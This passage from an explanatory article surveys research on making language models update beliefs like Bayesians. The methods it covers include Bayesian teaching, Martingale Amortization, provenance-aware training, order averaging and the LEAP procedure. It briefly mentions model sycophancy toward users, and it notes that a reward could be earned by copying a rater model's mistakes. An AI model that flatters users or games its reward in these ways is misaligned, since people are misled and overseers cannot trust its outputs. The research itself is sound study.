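Fine-tuning models to copy an updater with a uniform prior may have made them lose some useful knowledge. In tests with 500 human participants, the fine-tuned models improved from round to round, but not all of them beat their original versions, which did well from the start. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) explains that models without this training often assume that everyone wants the cheapest flight. That assumption is wrong for the simulated users, whose preferences vary evenly, but it fits many real people.

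### As Bayesian as their beliefs allow

In October 2026, Tsvilodub and colleagues examined where these fine-tuned models still made errors. The Gemma model trained on guesses agreed with the ideal recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. When the model trained on guesses was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the ideal updater's second choice and 17% to the updater's last choice.

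A wrong recommendation can come from a wrong belief about the user or from a poor choice based on a correct belief. To separate these, the researchers trained simple decoders to read beliefs about the user's preferences from the model's internal activity. A program then calculated the best flight for those beliefs. The program's recommendations matched the ideal ones in 86% of cases, barely more than the model's own 84%. For the model trained on correct answers, the program raised agreement from 69% to 78%.

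This explains the limit in the paper's title. The model trained on guesses turns its beliefs into choices almost as well as those beliefs allow, so further gains have to come from better beliefs. But if the decoder misses part of what the model represents, the model's beliefs could support more than 86% agreement, and the model would be failing to use some of its information.

The researchers also inserted particular preferences into the models' internal activity and checked whether the recommendations changed when they should and not otherwise. The model trained on guesses passed this test 77% of the time, while the other passed 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

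Shuffling the first four rounds did not significantly change how often either model agreed with the ideal updater. This result does not establish order invariance, because a model could change many individual recommendations and still agree equally often.

### Training for consistency

Bayesian teaching requires a task for which someone can calculate the ideal guesses. Other methods instead train a model to be consistent with itself.

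In *From Drift to Coherence*, Llama-3.1-8B answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context. The martingale property requires its probabilities to stay constant on average, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. To correct this drift, the paper's method, Martingale Amortization, fine-tunes the model so that its early probabilities match the average of its later ones.

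This greatly reduced the drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, including on two question sets not used in training. Llama's accuracy stayed about the same as when the original model answered each question once, but the effect on calibration was inconsistent. On one set of science questions, the original model's calibration error was 0.125. After training, it was 0.085 when the prompt included five sampled answers from the model and 0.194 when it included one.

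The belief a model settles on may not be its best one. When the original Llama answered common-sense questions repeatedly, without sampled answers in the prompt, its settled beliefs were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it was asked once. The unusual instruction to keep answering may explain part of the drop, but matching a model's later beliefs is a doubtful goal if they are less accurate.

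Provenance-aware training targets double counting. Huang and colleagues, who had found that relaying a model's own estimates back to it raised its confidence, trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini on groups of prompts that present the same observations in different forms. The training penalises a model if its log-odds change after a report that only repeats an old observation. It also penalises the model if the effect of a new observation depends on how earlier ones were repeated, or if reordering the reports changes the result.

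Compared with ordinary training on the correct probabilities, this reduced the drift after eight relays from 1.01 to 0.09 in Qwen and from 1.11 to 0.12 in Phi. The models still updated on new evidence. In one test, the same author reported the same result either as a copy or as a new measurement, and the difference between Qwen's responses to the two versions rose from about 3% of the correct difference to 78%.

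In one training run of Qwen, the order penalty reduced a measure of order sensitivity from 0.043 to 0.036 but raised the drift after eight relays from 0.075 to 0.096. The increase is small, since these drifts would move a probability of 50% to 51.9% and 52.4% respectively, and one run is not enough to tell whether the trade-off is general. A more important limitation is that the prompts stated where every report came from, which real documents often do not.

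### Averaging over orders

A simple way to correct order effects is to run the model on the same evidence in several orders and average the probabilities. Averaging over every possible order makes the result completely independent of order, and averaging over a sample of orders makes it approximately independent, but neither ensures that the average is correct.

Suppose a model starts at 50% and reads one report worth +3 in log-odds and another worth −1. The correct total is +2, a probability of 0.88. If the model has a prior weight of 0.5 and an evidence weight of 1, its results are:

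favourable report first: 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5, a probability of 0.62

favourable report last: 0.5 × (−1) + 3 = +2.5, a probability of 0.92

The average is 0.77 whichever order comes first, but it is still 11 points too low. Averaging cannot undo the discounting, because each report loses half its weight in one of the two orders. An informative prior would have kept only a quarter of its weight in either order.

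Averaging is still better than choosing an order at random. In the example, it reduces the expected squared distance to the correct probability from 0.034 to 0.012. But it removes only the additional loss that Chlon and colleagues attribute to relying on a single order, not the error in the averaged prediction itself.

Chlon, Karim and Awada (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, applied this method to 3,059 questions with accompanying evidence, using 16 orders for each. The averaged probabilities had lower loss and higher accuracy. The researchers warn that runs can agree on a wrong answer when the evidence is inadequate, so they added a rule for declining to answer. In a separate test on 528 questions, the system declined about a quarter and kept the rate of wrong answers below 1%. The rule needs an outside standard of correctness, such as known answers or a program that can check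 the system's answers.

### Hiding the model's earlier answer

Hiding a model's earlier answer can remove choice-supportive bias but expose a second error. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma 3 12B's answers, its confidence no longer rose without new evidence, but it fell much too far after disagreement.

Hiding the earlier answer therefore works best when no objection follows, or when the developer also changes how the model receives objections. It discards information if that answer was based on documents that are no longer in the context.

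### Asking for likelihoods separately

Another procedure uses a program, rather than the model, to combine the evidence. In *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model read each item of evidence in a separate prompt and described how strongly it supported each possible answer. The program converted these descriptions into likelihoods and combined them with a prior using Bayes' rule. It kept only one item from each group with a common source.

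For a given set of likelihoods, this means the order of the items does not affect the result. It also prevents the model from discounting its prior between items, because no prompt contains an earlier estimate. Grouping the items reduces double counting when the model identifies their shared source.

The researchers tested LEAP on forecasts and research questions with five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Compared with giving each model all the evidence in one prompt, LEAP raised accuracy by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points. It improved the Brier score in three models and left it about the same or slightly worse in the other two. The table shows a closer comparison on a subset of the questions:

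| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| All evidence in one prompt | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| The same with LEAP's prior, average of two runs | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP without a prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The full version of LEAP used about twice as many tokens as the single prompt, but the two averaged runs used a similar number and did worse. Without the prior, LEAP did worse than the single prompt.

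The earlier forecasting test, in which explicit Bayesian arithmetic did worse than a model's own updates, made a different comparison, so its result may not conflict with this one. In that test, the model updating on its own revised a written belief after each search, while the model compared with LEAP read everything at once. LEAP also elicited the likelihoods differently and removed reports with a common source.

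Reading items separately can cause errors when the meaning of one depends on another. Suppose 58 of 100 senators support a bill, according to one article, and the bill needs 60 votes, according to another. Alone, the first looks favourable and the second neutral, but together they suggest that the bill will fail, so multiplying their separate likelihoods would give the wrong result.

### A coherent model can be wrong

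Several of these remedies are meant to improve coherence, which developers can test without knowing the right answers. Such tests reveal some errors, because incoherent probabilities cannot all be right, but a model with wrong likelihoods can still pass every test if it is coherent.

Take again the claim with a prior of 0.3 and a signal that appears 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Suppose a model believes that these rates are 95% and 5%. It moves to 0.89 if the signal appears and to 0.02 if it does not, when the correct values are 0.63 and 0.10. The model expects the signal with probability 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32, so its expected future belief is

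0.32 × 0.89 + 0.68 × 0.02 = 0.30

The model satisfies the martingale property and Bayes' rule. If it treats every signal this way, it also satisfies order invariance, and no bookmaker could guarantee a profit from its bets. It is still badly overconfident. A model that swapped the two rates would be equally coherent but would forecast worse than one that ignored the signal.

Training on a formula has the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters follow specified updating rules on the Old Bailey trials. Some rules were deliberately biased because the aim was to simulate people. The average error in the models' beliefs fell from 0.24–0.28 to 0.17–0.23 with rule settings outside the training range. But the target beliefs depended on Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the strength of each piece of evidence, so a model could get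 a perfect reward by reproducing Gemini's mistakes. Human raters largely agreed with Gemini, which makes gross errors less likely.

### Frontier models and unfamiliar tasks

None of these experiments trained a model with more than 9 billion parameters. The new tasks used for testing were also fairly similar to the training tasks. The hotel and web shopping tasks still involved inferring preferences from choices, Martingale Amortization transferred to other multiple-choice questions, and the provenance tests used new topics and longer chains of reports in the same artificial format. The experiments did not test whether training made the models less sycophantic or better at using news.

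Procedures have had mixed results on stronger models. LEAP helped smaller commercial models and improved the average results when four existing agent systems supplied the evidence. Telling GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to follow Bayes' rule did not remove the differences that Cheng and colleagues found between the prosecution and defence orders. Other instructions had side effects. Warnings against sycophancy also made GPT-5.6 and recent Claude models less receptive to credible sources. Telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source once made them less accurate when the reports were independent.

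Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already combined stated rates almost perfectly, so teaching them the arithmetic would add little. The remaining problem is judging evidence in ordinary prose, where no formula gives the right answers to train on. Training can instead base rewards on the outcomes of past events, as Ye and colleagues did with their forecasters, but an outcome does not show which of a model's updates was wrong.
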